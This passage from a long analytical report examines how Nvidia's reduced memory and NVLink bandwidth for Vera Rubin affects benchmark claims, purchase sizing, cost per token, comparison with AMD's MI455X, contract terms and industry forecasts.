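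The spokesperson was also talking only about agent benchmarks, and CoreWeave's test wasn't one. In its July account of that test, Nvidia credited the rack's NVLink fabric and gave its bandwidth as 260 TB/s, the old figure. Nvidia may just have copied that number from the specification at the time. A pre-production rack can run at the final speed, or faster or slower, so CoreWeave's result is the one most likely to need correcting.

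### CoreWeave's test and its baseline

CoreWeave ran DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, with no follow-up turns. According to Ibarra and colleagues, the rack was an engineering sample from Dell with no scale-out network, so all traffic between GPUs went over NVLink.

CoreWeave says it used the same main optimisations on Rubin and on the Blackwell rack used for comparison. Both used NVFP4, ran prefill and decode on separate GPUs, and spread the model's experts over many GPUs. Both also used speculative decoding, in which a fast predictor drafts several tokens and the model checks them in one step. This yields more tokens each time the GPU reads the weights, so decode depends less on memory bandwidth.

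CoreWeave measured output tokens per second per megawatt, with the prefill GPUs' power included in the total. At about 150 tokens per second per user, Rubin produced ten times as many as GB200 NVL72, the first Blackwell rack. Ibarra and colleagues put the gain at less than threefold at low speeds and about sixfold near 200 tokens per second. Burke (2026), in *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results*, wrongly described the tenfold gain as holding across the full range of trade-offs between speed and total output.

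The GB200 results also dated from 2025. Ibarra and colleagues think it is somewhat reasonable to compare two systems soon after release, since Rubin's software will improve as Blackwell's did. But anyone buying in July 2026 would have run Blackwell with software that had improved for another year, so Ibarra and colleagues recalculated the gains against July 2026 results. They first converted their own data to CoreWeave's method, because SemiAnalysis normally divides output by the power of the decode GPUs alone.

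| Output speed per user (tokens/s) | Rubin's gain per megawatt over GB200 in 2025 | Rubin's gain per megawatt over GB300 in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | Under 3 at the lowest speeds | About 2 |
| 150 | About 10 | Between 2 and 4 |
| 200 | About 6 | About 4 |
| 300 | GB200 can't run this fast | 5.4 |

At 150 tokens per second, the choice of baseline changes the gain by a factor of at least 2.5, which is much larger than the bandwidth cut.

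The 5.4 ratio also needs careful interpretation. The introduction to the SemiAnalysis article gives it as a gain over GB200, but the data show that GB200 can't reach 300 tokens per second, so the comparison must be with GB300. The ratio is large because GB300 can barely run at that speed and its output has fallen sharply, while Rubin still produces about 96,000 tokens per second per megawatt.

SemiAnalysis also estimates the hourly cost of owning and running each GPU, rather than renting it, at $3.57 for Rubin, $2.36 for GB300 and $1.84 for GB200. This includes the hardware, electricity and data centre. A Rubin GPU has to produce 1.5 times as many tokens as a GB300 GPU to match its cost per token. At up to 100 tokens per second per user, Rubin's tokens cost about two-thirds as much as GB200's. At 200 to 250, they cost about a third as much as GB200's, and at 300 they cost a fifth as much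 as GB300's. Only Rubin can run at 350 tokens per second per user, where it costs $4.18 per million output tokens.

### Why the gain depends so much on speed

Rubin has 2.4 times Blackwell's memory bandwidth, but some of these gains are much larger. Part of the difference comes from software and from comparing systems at a fixed speed per user.

Suppose a GPU holds 80 GB of weights, each user has 2 GB of KV cache, and memory bandwidth is the only limit on decode. To give every user 80 tokens per second, the GPU has to complete 80 steps per second. At 8 TB/s, a Blackwell Ultra GPU can read 100 GB per step. The weights take up 80 GB of that, which leaves 20 GB, enough for 10 users. A Rubin GPU has 2.4 times the bandwidth, 19.2 TB/s, so it can read 240 GB per step. That leaves 160 GB after the weights, enough for 80 users, or eight times as many.

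| Required speed (tokens/s per user) | Users, Blackwell Ultra | Users, Rubin at 22 TB/s | Users, Rubin at 19.2 TB/s | Gain over Blackwell Ultra at 19.2 TB/s | Users lost to the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 104 | 104 | 2.6 | 0% |
| 70 | 17 | 104 | 97 | 5.7 | 7% |
| 80 | 10 | 97 | 80 | 8 | 18% |
| 95 | 2 | 75 | 61 | 30.5 | 19% |
| 200 | 0 | 15 | 8 | – | 47% |

The numbers are invented, but in general Rubin's advantage grows as the required speed approaches Blackwell's limit, even though the hardware stays the same. At 50 tokens per second, memory capacity limits Rubin to 104 users, so the bandwidth cut does not reduce the number it can serve.

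At high speeds, though, the cut can reduce throughput by more than the 12.7% that roofline arithmetic suggests. That figure applies when the number of users stays the same and each of them gets slower output. If the operator has promised a fixed speed, reading the weights still takes as much bandwidth as before, so the whole cut comes out of the bandwidth left for users' caches, and the rack can serve fewer users. The loss is greatest near the maximum speed Rubin can reach. If CoreWeave's rack ran at 22 TB/s, its result at 350 tokens per second per user is therefore the most likely to overstate what a production rack can do, while its results at low speeds could be nearly right.

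If production racks delivered a fifth fewer tokens than CoreWeave's sample, Rubin's lead over GB300 would drop from 2x to 1.6x at moderate speeds and from 4x to 3.2x near 200 tokens per second. Its cost advantage over GB200 would shrink from 1.5x to 1.2x at speeds up to 100 tokens per second. Rubin would still be ahead in all three comparisons, but it would lose a larger share of its advantage where its lead was already small.

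### AgentX and AgentPerf

The 30-fold gain in Nvidia's statement comes from AgentX, a test of how well a system serves coding agents. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra launched it for SemiAnalysis on 24 August (*AgentX*, 2026). The benchmark is open source and uses contexts of up to a million tokens. It replays recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, including the pauses when the agent was waiting for its tools. The caches still take up memory during those pauses, as they would in a real service.

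More than 95% of the cache lookups in AgentX succeed, so the GPU rarely reprocesses old text. This makes agents more sensitive to memory bandwidth than the earlier estimate of 6.3% extra time per coding-agent call implies. If caching removed 95% of the prefill in that estimate, decode would take 94% of the remaining time, and the memory cut would add nearly 14% to the time per call.

Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that Rubin delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300 and a cost per token up to 35 times lower. In its technical account, Nvidia says it measured the 30-fold gain itself, running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user, and that SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result. A gain this large would be less surprising if 160 tokens per second per user is close to Blackwell's maximum speed for this model, because the throughput ratio rises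 steeply near that limit.

Nvidia's 35-fold claim about cost is harder to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's figures. In the CoreWeave comparison at 300 tokens per second, Rubin's lead over GB300 was 5.4-fold per megawatt but only 5-fold per dollar, because Rubin costs more to own. On the same assumptions, a 30-fold gain per megawatt would be about 28-fold per dollar. Nvidia may have assumed different costs or picked a different speed. By October, its spokesperson was citing a 30-fold gain for both measures.

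SemiAnalysis's pages do not confirm the figure of 30. The subtitle of the launch article lists GB300, AMD's MI355 and Nvidia's B200, but not Rubin. Another SemiAnalysis page compares GB200 with GB300 on AgentX. The comparison therefore uses Blackwell results that the tester has published, but the only Rubin results are Nvidia's. In the October statement, "third-party" correctly describes who designed AgentX, but not who measured Rubin's score.

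AgentPerf, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, instead counts how many agents a system can run at once per accelerator or per megawatt. According to Nvidia, the system must stay within limits on output speed and on the wait for the first token. Nvidia reported that in the first round, GB300 ran up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as Hopper, the generation before Blackwell.

People have also cited a gain of roughly 5.7 times over GB300 as Artificial Analysis's result for Rubin, but this figure remains unconfirmed. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) says that Rubin leads on AgentPerf but gives no number.

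Gains of 5.7 and 30 could both be correct. In the example above, comparing the same two GPUs gives both gains, at required speeds of 70 and 95 tokens per second. AgentPerf sets its own speed requirements, and the looser they are, the more work Blackwell can do. The figures could also differ because one is per GPU and the other per megawatt. Anyone quoting either figure should give the model, the required speed and the unit.

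### The MLPerf results

The most detailed public figures for Rubin come from MLPerf, a family of benchmarks run by the industry group MLCommons. MLPerf Endpoints tests coding agents and business workflows. In its longer sessions, the median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th, so the caches become very large. Nvidia (2026) gives provisional Rubin results for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, alongside verified results for GB300.

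| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Time to first token (90th percentile) | 4.7 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 1,294 | 46 |

Nvidia advertises a gain of more than ten times per kilowatt, and the figures give 11 times. The same pair of runs gives a gain of 28 times per GPU, about 2.5 times as large, because Nvidia counts about 3.2 kilowatts for each Rubin GPU and 1.25 for each GB300 GPU.

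GB300 was probably close to its limit, handling only one request per GPU while Rubin handled 32. But it ran somewhat faster than the required 50 tokens per second, so it could perhaps have served a few more users. Rubin users waited about twice as long for the first token as GB300 users.

Nvidia entered Rubin in MLPerf's "Available" category, which is meant for systems that customers can buy or rent, and MLCommons published the results on 9 November, after the specification change. This makes Endpoints the best evidence of how a production Rubin system performs. But the listing doesn't give the memory speed, and the result would be hard to interpret even if it did. At 19.2 TB/s each, the 32 Rubin GPUs have 1.6 times the combined memory bandwidth of the 48 GB300 GPUs, compared with 1.8 times at 22 TB/s. Rubin's total output was 19 times as high, so most of the gain must come from something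 other than the difference in memory bandwidth.

SemiAnalysis found a similar result within the Blackwell generation. In its tests with DeepSeek V4 Pro, GB300 produced up to 2.83 times the throughput of GB200, although both have 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth per GPU. GB300 has 50% more memory, which made it possible to divide the work better between GPUs. Since throughput can nearly triple at the same bandwidth, one can't infer a GPU's bandwidth from its throughput.

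Training results are closer to what the hardware ratios predict. MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. Nvidia (2026) reports that Rubin achieved up to twice the performance of Blackwell Ultra per GPU on this test. Rubin also scaled well. Koparkar reports that DeepSeek-V3 took 16 minutes to train on 256 GPUs and about four minutes on 1,024.

The formula from the previous section gives nearly the same gain. Its training example had shares of 0.65 for compute, 0.30 for memory and 0.05 for links. If those shares hold on Blackwell Ultra and Rubin doubles the compute speed, as Ibarra and colleagues say its matrix units do, the expected gains are:

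at the old bandwidths: 1 ÷ (0.65/2 + 0.30/2.75 + 0.05/2) = 2.18

at the new bandwidths: 1 ÷ (0.65/2 + 0.30/2.4 + 0.05/1.67) = 2.08

Both round to 2, which suggests that the formula is reasonable for training, but a result of "up to 2x" is far too coarse to reveal a difference of 5%.

### How to measure the cut directly

The cleanest experiment would change only the memory speed of one rack and keep the software, model and power limit the same. Production memory may not run reliably at 22 TB/s, but an owner could test a lower speed instead, if Nvidia's tools allow it. The output lost by slowing the memory from 19.2 to 16.8 TB/s would be a good guide to the output lost in the similar cut from 22 to 19.2 TB/s.

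The eight-GPU board may allow the same comparison without special settings. If its GPUs have seven memory stacks, each GPU has 16.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, 12.5% less than a GPU in the NVL72. A tester could run a model that fits on one GPU in both systems and compare decode speeds at several batch sizes. The board's GPUs may also have slightly slower compute, so the tester could time a long prefill on both systems to measure any difference and allow for it in the decode results.

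This comparison would not measure the effect of the NVLink cut, because both systems have 3.0 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per GPU. An engineer could imitate a slower link by padding every transfer between GPUs with 20% extra data. Large transfers would then take about as long as on a link with one-sixth less bandwidth, and the drop in useful output would show how much the NVLink cut affects the workload.

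## Deciding what to change in a purchase or a forecast

Before changing an order, a buyer should check where the plan's output figure came from. If it was calculated from the launch specification of 22 TB/s, it is too high for any work limited by memory bandwidth. A figure measured on a production rack already reflects the lower bandwidth, so correcting it would count the cut twice. Plans that used the September 2025 target of 20.5 TB/s need at most 6.8% more GPUs to make up for the slower memory, and plans that used the original 13 TB/s need no more.

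### Resizing a plan for 100 racks

To keep the planned output, the buyer has to increase the number of racks by the same factor as the running time. For work limited only by memory bandwidth, a buyer who planned on 100 racks would need 100 × 22/19.2 = 114.6, which rounds up to 115. The table shows the same calculation for other kinds of work, using the shares of compute, memory and link time estimated earlier.

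| Work | Racks needed for the planned output | Output of 100 racks | Cost per token at an unchanged price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited by compute | 100 | 100% | unchanged |
| Mixture-of-experts training | 106 | 94.9% | +5.4% |
| Coding agent, prompts processed in full | 107 | 94.1% | +6.3% |
| Coding agent, prompts mostly cached | 114 | 87.9% | +13.7% |
| Chat | 114 | 87.7% | +14.0% |
| Limited by memory bandwidth | 115 | 87.3% | +14.6% |
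| Limited by NVLink | 120 | 83.3% | +20.0% |

The cost per token rises whether or not the buyer adds racks. In the earlier decode example, a GPU's output fell from 4,400 to 3,840 tokens per second. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $3.57 per GPU-hour, that raises the cost of a million tokens from 22.5 to 25.8 cents. At the same rate, 100 racks cost about $225 million a year to own and run, and the 15 extra racks add $34 million.

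A service that promises a fixed speed to each user can need more than this. In the earlier example at 80 tokens per second, the cut reduced users per GPU from 97 to 80, so the operator would need 21% more GPUs.

The site may not have enough power for the extra racks. At up to 220 kilowatts each, 100 racks draw up to 22 megawatts and 115 draw up to 25.3. Work limited by memory bandwidth leaves some of the compute idle, so the buyer may be able to run the GPUs at their 1,800-watt setting instead of 2,300. That would save about 36 kilowatts per rack and bring the draw of 115 racks down to about 21 megawatts. This only works if the memory keeps its full speed at the lower setting, which the buyer should test on one rack first.

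### Choosing between the NVL72 and the NVL8

The eight-GPU board needs a separate calculation because each of its GPUs apparently has seven memory stacks. Work that is limited by memory bandwidth and was planned for 100 boards at the June specification now needs 131, or 136 if Nvidia's rounded total of 130 TB/s is exact.

The board's smaller memory also limits which models fit. The maximum model size falls from 1.15 trillion to about 1.0 trillion parameters with 16-bit weights, from 2.3 to 2.0 trillion with 8-bit weights, and from 4.1 to 3.6 trillion in NVFP4. These figures leave no room for KV caches, so the practical limits are lower. Few models are likely to fall between the old and new limits. Qwen3.8, for example, has 2.4 trillion parameters, so it was already too large for the board in 8 bits and still fits in NVFP4.

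For very large models, the bigger loss is in the number of long texts the board can handle at once. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.49 TB in a four-bit format and 1.09 TB in Rubin's new three-bit format. The table shows how much memory that leaves for caches. It assumes 327,680 bytes of cache per token, as in Llama-3-70B, and sessions of 200,000 tokens.

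| System and weight format | Memory left for caches | Sessions of 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| NVL8 in June, four-bit | 817 GB | 12 |
| NVL8 now, four-bit | 529 GB | 8 |
| NVL8 now, three-bit | 922 GB | 14 |
| NVL72, four-bit | 19,249 GB | 293 |

Kimi K3 may need less cache per token, which would raise all the session counts, but the board would still have lost 35% of its cache space. At this cache size, the board can hold only one million-token context, while the June version would have held two. The three-bit format more than makes up for the lost memory if it is accurate enough for the task.

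The NVL72 also has four times as much cache space per GPU as the current NVL8, because it can spread one copy of the weights over 72 GPUs. Operators often keep several copies of some weights, which reduces this advantage. The NVL8 remains a reasonable choice for models of a few hundred billion parameters, especially in a data centre that can't power or cool a full rack. For multi-trillion-parameter models with long contexts, a buyer should treat it as a different product from the NVL72 and ask for separate benchmarks.

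### Comparing Rubin with AMD's MI455X

The revision widened AMD's lead in memory bandwidth from 6% to 21%. AMD launched the MI455X on 23 July 2026 and lists it with 432 GB of HBM4 and 23.3 TB/s. According to Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X*, its twelve stacks run at about 7.6 Gb/s per pin, compared with 9.4 for Rubin's eight. (Olšan gives pin speeds about twice as high for both products, having assumed half the interface width, but the bandwidth totals are right.)

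| Per GPU | Rubin in June | Rubin now | MI455X |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4 capacity | 288 GB | 288 GB | 432 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s |
| Link to other GPUs in the rack, both directions | 3.6 TB/s | 3.0 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |
| Scale-out network, both directions | 0.40 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | 0.60 TB/s |
| Four-bit compute without skipping zeros | 35 petaflops | 35 petaflops | 40.3 petaflops |

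AMD has also changed its bandwidth figure, raising it from about 19.6 to 23.3 TB/s per GPU. At CES in January, Tom's Hardware reported total memory bandwidth of 1.4 petabytes per second for Helios, AMD's rack of 72 MI455X GPUs, or about 19.4 TB/s each. *Built for AI Factories*, a page from TensorWave, which rents out AMD hardware, still lists 19.6 TB/s. The increase took the pin speed from about 6.4 to 7.6 Gb/s. That is still below the HBM4 standard's 8 Gb/s, so AMD is less likely than Nvidia was to have to lower its figure for lack of fast stacks. But AMD needs 50% more stacks per GPU than Nvidia, and memory makers can't fill their orders.

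The MI455X's extra memory capacity may matter more than its extra bandwidth. It has 50% more memory than Rubin, so Kimi K3's four-bit weights fit on four MI455X GPUs but need six Rubin GPUs. The same advantage helped GB300 outperform GB200 in SemiAnalysis's tests. The extra capacity helps least in services that promise high speed, because filling it with more users slows the output each of them gets. If every decode step read the whole memory, an MI455X could run 54 steps per second and a Rubin GPU 67.

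AMD's lead in memory bandwidth also shrinks when power is taken into account, from 21% per rack to about 9% per kilowatt. This comparison uses AlgeriaTech's figure of close to 245 kilowatts for a full Helios rack and the NVL72's upper limit of 220 kilowatts.

AMD lists 31 TB of memory and 1.67 PB/s of memory bandwidth for its whole rack, compared with 20.7 TB and 1.38 PB/s for Nvidia's NVL72. StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios* lists the AMD rack's bandwidth between GPUs as 260 TB/s, the total Nvidia advertised for NVLink before cutting it to 216 TB/s. The two companies' links are hard to compare on these totals alone, because the speed of small transfers depends mostly on delay. Ibarra and colleagues say the delay on Blackwell's NVLink was several times that on Google's and Amazon's chips, though Rubin reduces it.

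Nvidia has more experience with rack-scale systems. Helios is AMD's first, while the NVL72 design is in its second generation. AMD may meet reliability problems like those Nvidia had with the copper backplane of its Blackwell racks. Nvidia also has an advantage in software. Rubin can run the low-level programs that engineers wrote for Blackwell, though they need tuning to reach full speed. ServeTheHome calls the MI455X "a GPU unlike anything AMD has done before", so its software may take longer to mature.

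A buyer can calculate how far AMD's software can fall short of Nvidia's before AMD's lead in memory bandwidth disappears. For work limited by that bandwidth, the two GPUs perform equally if AMD's software achieves 82% as large a share of the theoretical bandwidth as Nvidia's does (19.2/23.3), a shortfall of 18%. Under Rubin's old specification, a shortfall of 6% would have erased the lead.

Few measured results were available when Ibarra and colleagues compared the systems in July. AMD's own figures for the MI455X used GPT-OSS 120B, whose four-bit weights take up only about 64 GB. That fits easily on one GPU, so the model is a poor test of either the large memory or the links. AMD had promised to submit results to InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public benchmark. Until a buyer has such results for a model like its own, the 21% figure justifies testing an MI455X but not ordering one.

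Delivery dates need the same care. AlgeriaTech reported in August that Helios was in full production, but Nvidia began saying similar things about Vera Rubin months before it shipped in volume. *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (Peterson, 2026) describes Rubin in mid-November as available but scarce at Oracle, CoreWeave, Crusoe and Google Cloud. A buyer who needs capacity soon should compare the dates each supplier will commit to in writing, since a delay of a few months can easily reduce output by more than a 21% difference in bandwidth would.

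### Other specifications and prices that may change

The NVL72 may also ship with half the planned CPU memory. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Reportedly Cuts Vera Rubin Memory Capacity as HBM4 Costs Rise* describes an industry analysis in which Nvidia replaces 192 GB memory modules with 96 GB ones. That would reduce CPU memory from about 55 TB to 28 TB per rack and leave the GPUs' 20.7 TB of HBM4 unchanged. Nvidia has not confirmed the change, but its specification lists "up to" 1.5 TB per CPU, which would allow a smaller amount.

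Halving the CPU memory would hardly affect a single chat reply, but it could slow a service for agents. Operators keep the caches of waiting agents in this memory, and Nexithon Technologies says most of the Rubin configurations that Artificial Analysis tested did the same. If caches filled all of the memory, a rack could hold about 1,300 of the 42 GB caches from the earlier example with the full amount and about 660 with half. When the memory is full, the system has to fetch caches from slower storage or recompute them. The speed of the CPU memory need not fall, because the number of modules would stay the same.

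According to Digital Citizen, the smaller modules would cut the cost of this memory from about $1.2 million per rack to $586,000, and a version with a quarter of the memory would cut it to $293,000. Halving the memory would save nearly 7% of the estimated $9.1 million cost of a rack, so a buyer who accepts less memory should ask for a lower price.

HBM4 may also become more expensive. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* links to a report in which Bernstein, a research firm, expects the price of HBM4 to triple to $53 per gigabyte. At that price, the HBM4 in one NVL72 would cost $1.1 million, about $730,000 more than before. Digital Citizen reports an earlier estimate of $7.8 million for the complete rack. If buyers paid the whole increase from that estimate to $9.1 million, their hardware cost per token would rise by 17%, which is more than the memory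 cut adds even for work that depends entirely on memory bandwidth. The higher rack price would also raise the cost of compute-limited work, which the bandwidth cut does not affect.

These are analysts' estimates, but prices seem likely to change. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027.

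Waiting for Rubin Ultra is also risky. In July, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) covered a SemiAnalysis report that problems with a large circuit board had delayed Kyber, the new rack for that GPU. Nvidia had reportedly also dropped a stopgap design after customers objected, which would leave it with no proven way to connect more Rubin Ultra GPUs than its current rack holds. *NVIDIA Quashes Rubin & Kyber Rack Delay Rumors* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported that Nvidia denied the delay a day later and said its "chip roadmap" was intact, which would be true even if only the rack were late. A buyer considering Rubin Ultra should treat its memory capacity, bandwidth and rack size as provisional until Nvidia commits to them in an order.

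### Terms to ask for in the contract

The most useful protection is an acceptance test that the system must pass before the buyer makes the final payment. The contract should state the required results as numbers rather than refer to Nvidia's website, where the specification has already changed once.

| Item | What the contract could specify |
|---|---|
| HBM4 bandwidth | A minimum measured read speed for every GPU, at the power limit the buyer will use |
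| NVLink bandwidth | A minimum between any two GPUs, and another with all GPUs sending at once |
| Memory capacity | Gigabytes of HBM4 per GPU and of CPU memory per tray, without "up to" |
| Scale-out network | The number and speed of ports per tray, and the network each one serves |
| Output | Tokens per second for a named model, text length and speed per user |

The minimum for memory bandwidth has to be below 19.2 TB/s, because no program reaches the theoretical maximum. If a good reference rack reaches 90% of that maximum, for example, the buyer could require 17 TB/s. A GPU whose memory ran at the standard 8 Gb/s would reach about 14.7 TB/s and fail. The test should run long enough for the memory to reach its working temperature. Every GPU should pass, because when many GPUs work in step, the slowest one holds up the rest.

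The output test matters most to the buyer's finances, but it can't replace the hardware tests. A supplier could pass it by running better software on slower hardware, and the buyer would then miss out on the extra output that software would have produced on full-speed hardware. The hardware tests also help find the cause if output is too low.

Customers who rent can ask for a price per token instead of per GPU-hour, so that the provider bears the risk of slower hardware. If they pay by the hour, they should ask whether the GPUs are in an NVL72 or an NVL8. Small buyers will probably struggle to negotiate discounts or penalties while Rubin is scarce. Suppliers have less reason to refuse more modest requests, such as a written capacity and a right to reject faulty GPUs.

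### Correcting a forecast

Forecasts of AI computing power usually count operations per second, and those barely change. A hundred NVL72 racks still have a peak of 252 exaflops (252 quintillion operations per second) in dense NVFP4. Only the NVL8's training ratings fell, by about 4 to 7%. Forecasts of how long a training run takes should allow for lower efficiency. In the earlier mixture-of-experts example, the same run takes 5.4% longer.

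Forecasts of tokens served need a larger correction. The 100-megawatt site in the Hot Chips slides that ServeTheHome reproduced still has the same peak compute. But if memory bandwidth limits its work, it produces 12.7% fewer tokens from the same power than it would have at 22 TB/s per GPU.

The cut lowers a forecast for the whole industry by less than a forecast for Rubin alone, because much of the installed hardware isn't Rubin. If Rubin was expected to produce 40% of all tokens and spend 80% of its time waiting for memory, its output would be 10.4% lower than expected, and the industry's total would be 4.2% lower. The 40% and 80% are invented, so forecasters would need to use their own estimates.

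Even losing the full 12.7% of capacity would delay a fast-growing industry only briefly. NVIDIA reported that its data-centre revenue grew by 110% in the year to October. If the capacity to serve tokens grew at that rate, it would make up the loss in a little over two months. Revenue is an imperfect measure of capacity because prices change too. Still, uncertainty about how many racks are delivered will usually affect a forecast more than the bandwidth cut.

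Forecasters of HBM demand should still assume eight stacks per GPU for the NVL72, because the slower pins do not change how many stacks each GPU needs. They should reduce the number to seven for the NVL8.

### Orders, deliveries and Nvidia's November results

Nvidia's latest results show no visible effect of the revision on sales. Revenue for the quarter was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres. Shilov reports that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale. If all of that came from complete racks at $9.1 million each, that would be about 2,200 racks, although Nvidia's actual revenue per rack may be quite different.

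The quarter is a poor test, however, because it ended on 25 October, the day before the press reported the lower figures. Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter is more informative. *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the company expects revenue of $130 billion, excluding China, which is 12% more than in the quarter just ended. *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) says the forecast was above analysts' expectations. Shilov reports that Nvidia also raised its forecast for the 2028 fiscal year. If large customers had cancelled orders over the bandwidth cut, Nvidia would have had little reason to raise its forecasts three weeks later.

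Customers may have minded the lower bandwidth even if sales didn't fall, because when demand exceeds supply, another buyer replaces any who cancels. The largest customers may also have known about the change early. Olšan writes that the first of them had samples in February, so they could have measured the bandwidth and adjusted their plans months before Nvidia changed its website.

TecStudio reported on 29 October that Nvidia had started shipping the NVL72 to customers the previous week, but Peterson dates volume shipments to August. The $20 billion in revenue fits August better, because the quarter closed only days after the start date TecStudio gives. However, Nvidia may record a sale when its parts reach a system builder, weeks before the customer receives a finished rack. Neither TecStudio nor Peterson links the timing of deliveries to the change in bandwidth.

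Dissatisfaction would probably appear first in the prices cloud companies charge for Rubin or a larger share of new orders going to AMD. Nvidia's total revenue would be slow to reflect either change while the company can sell every GPU it makes.
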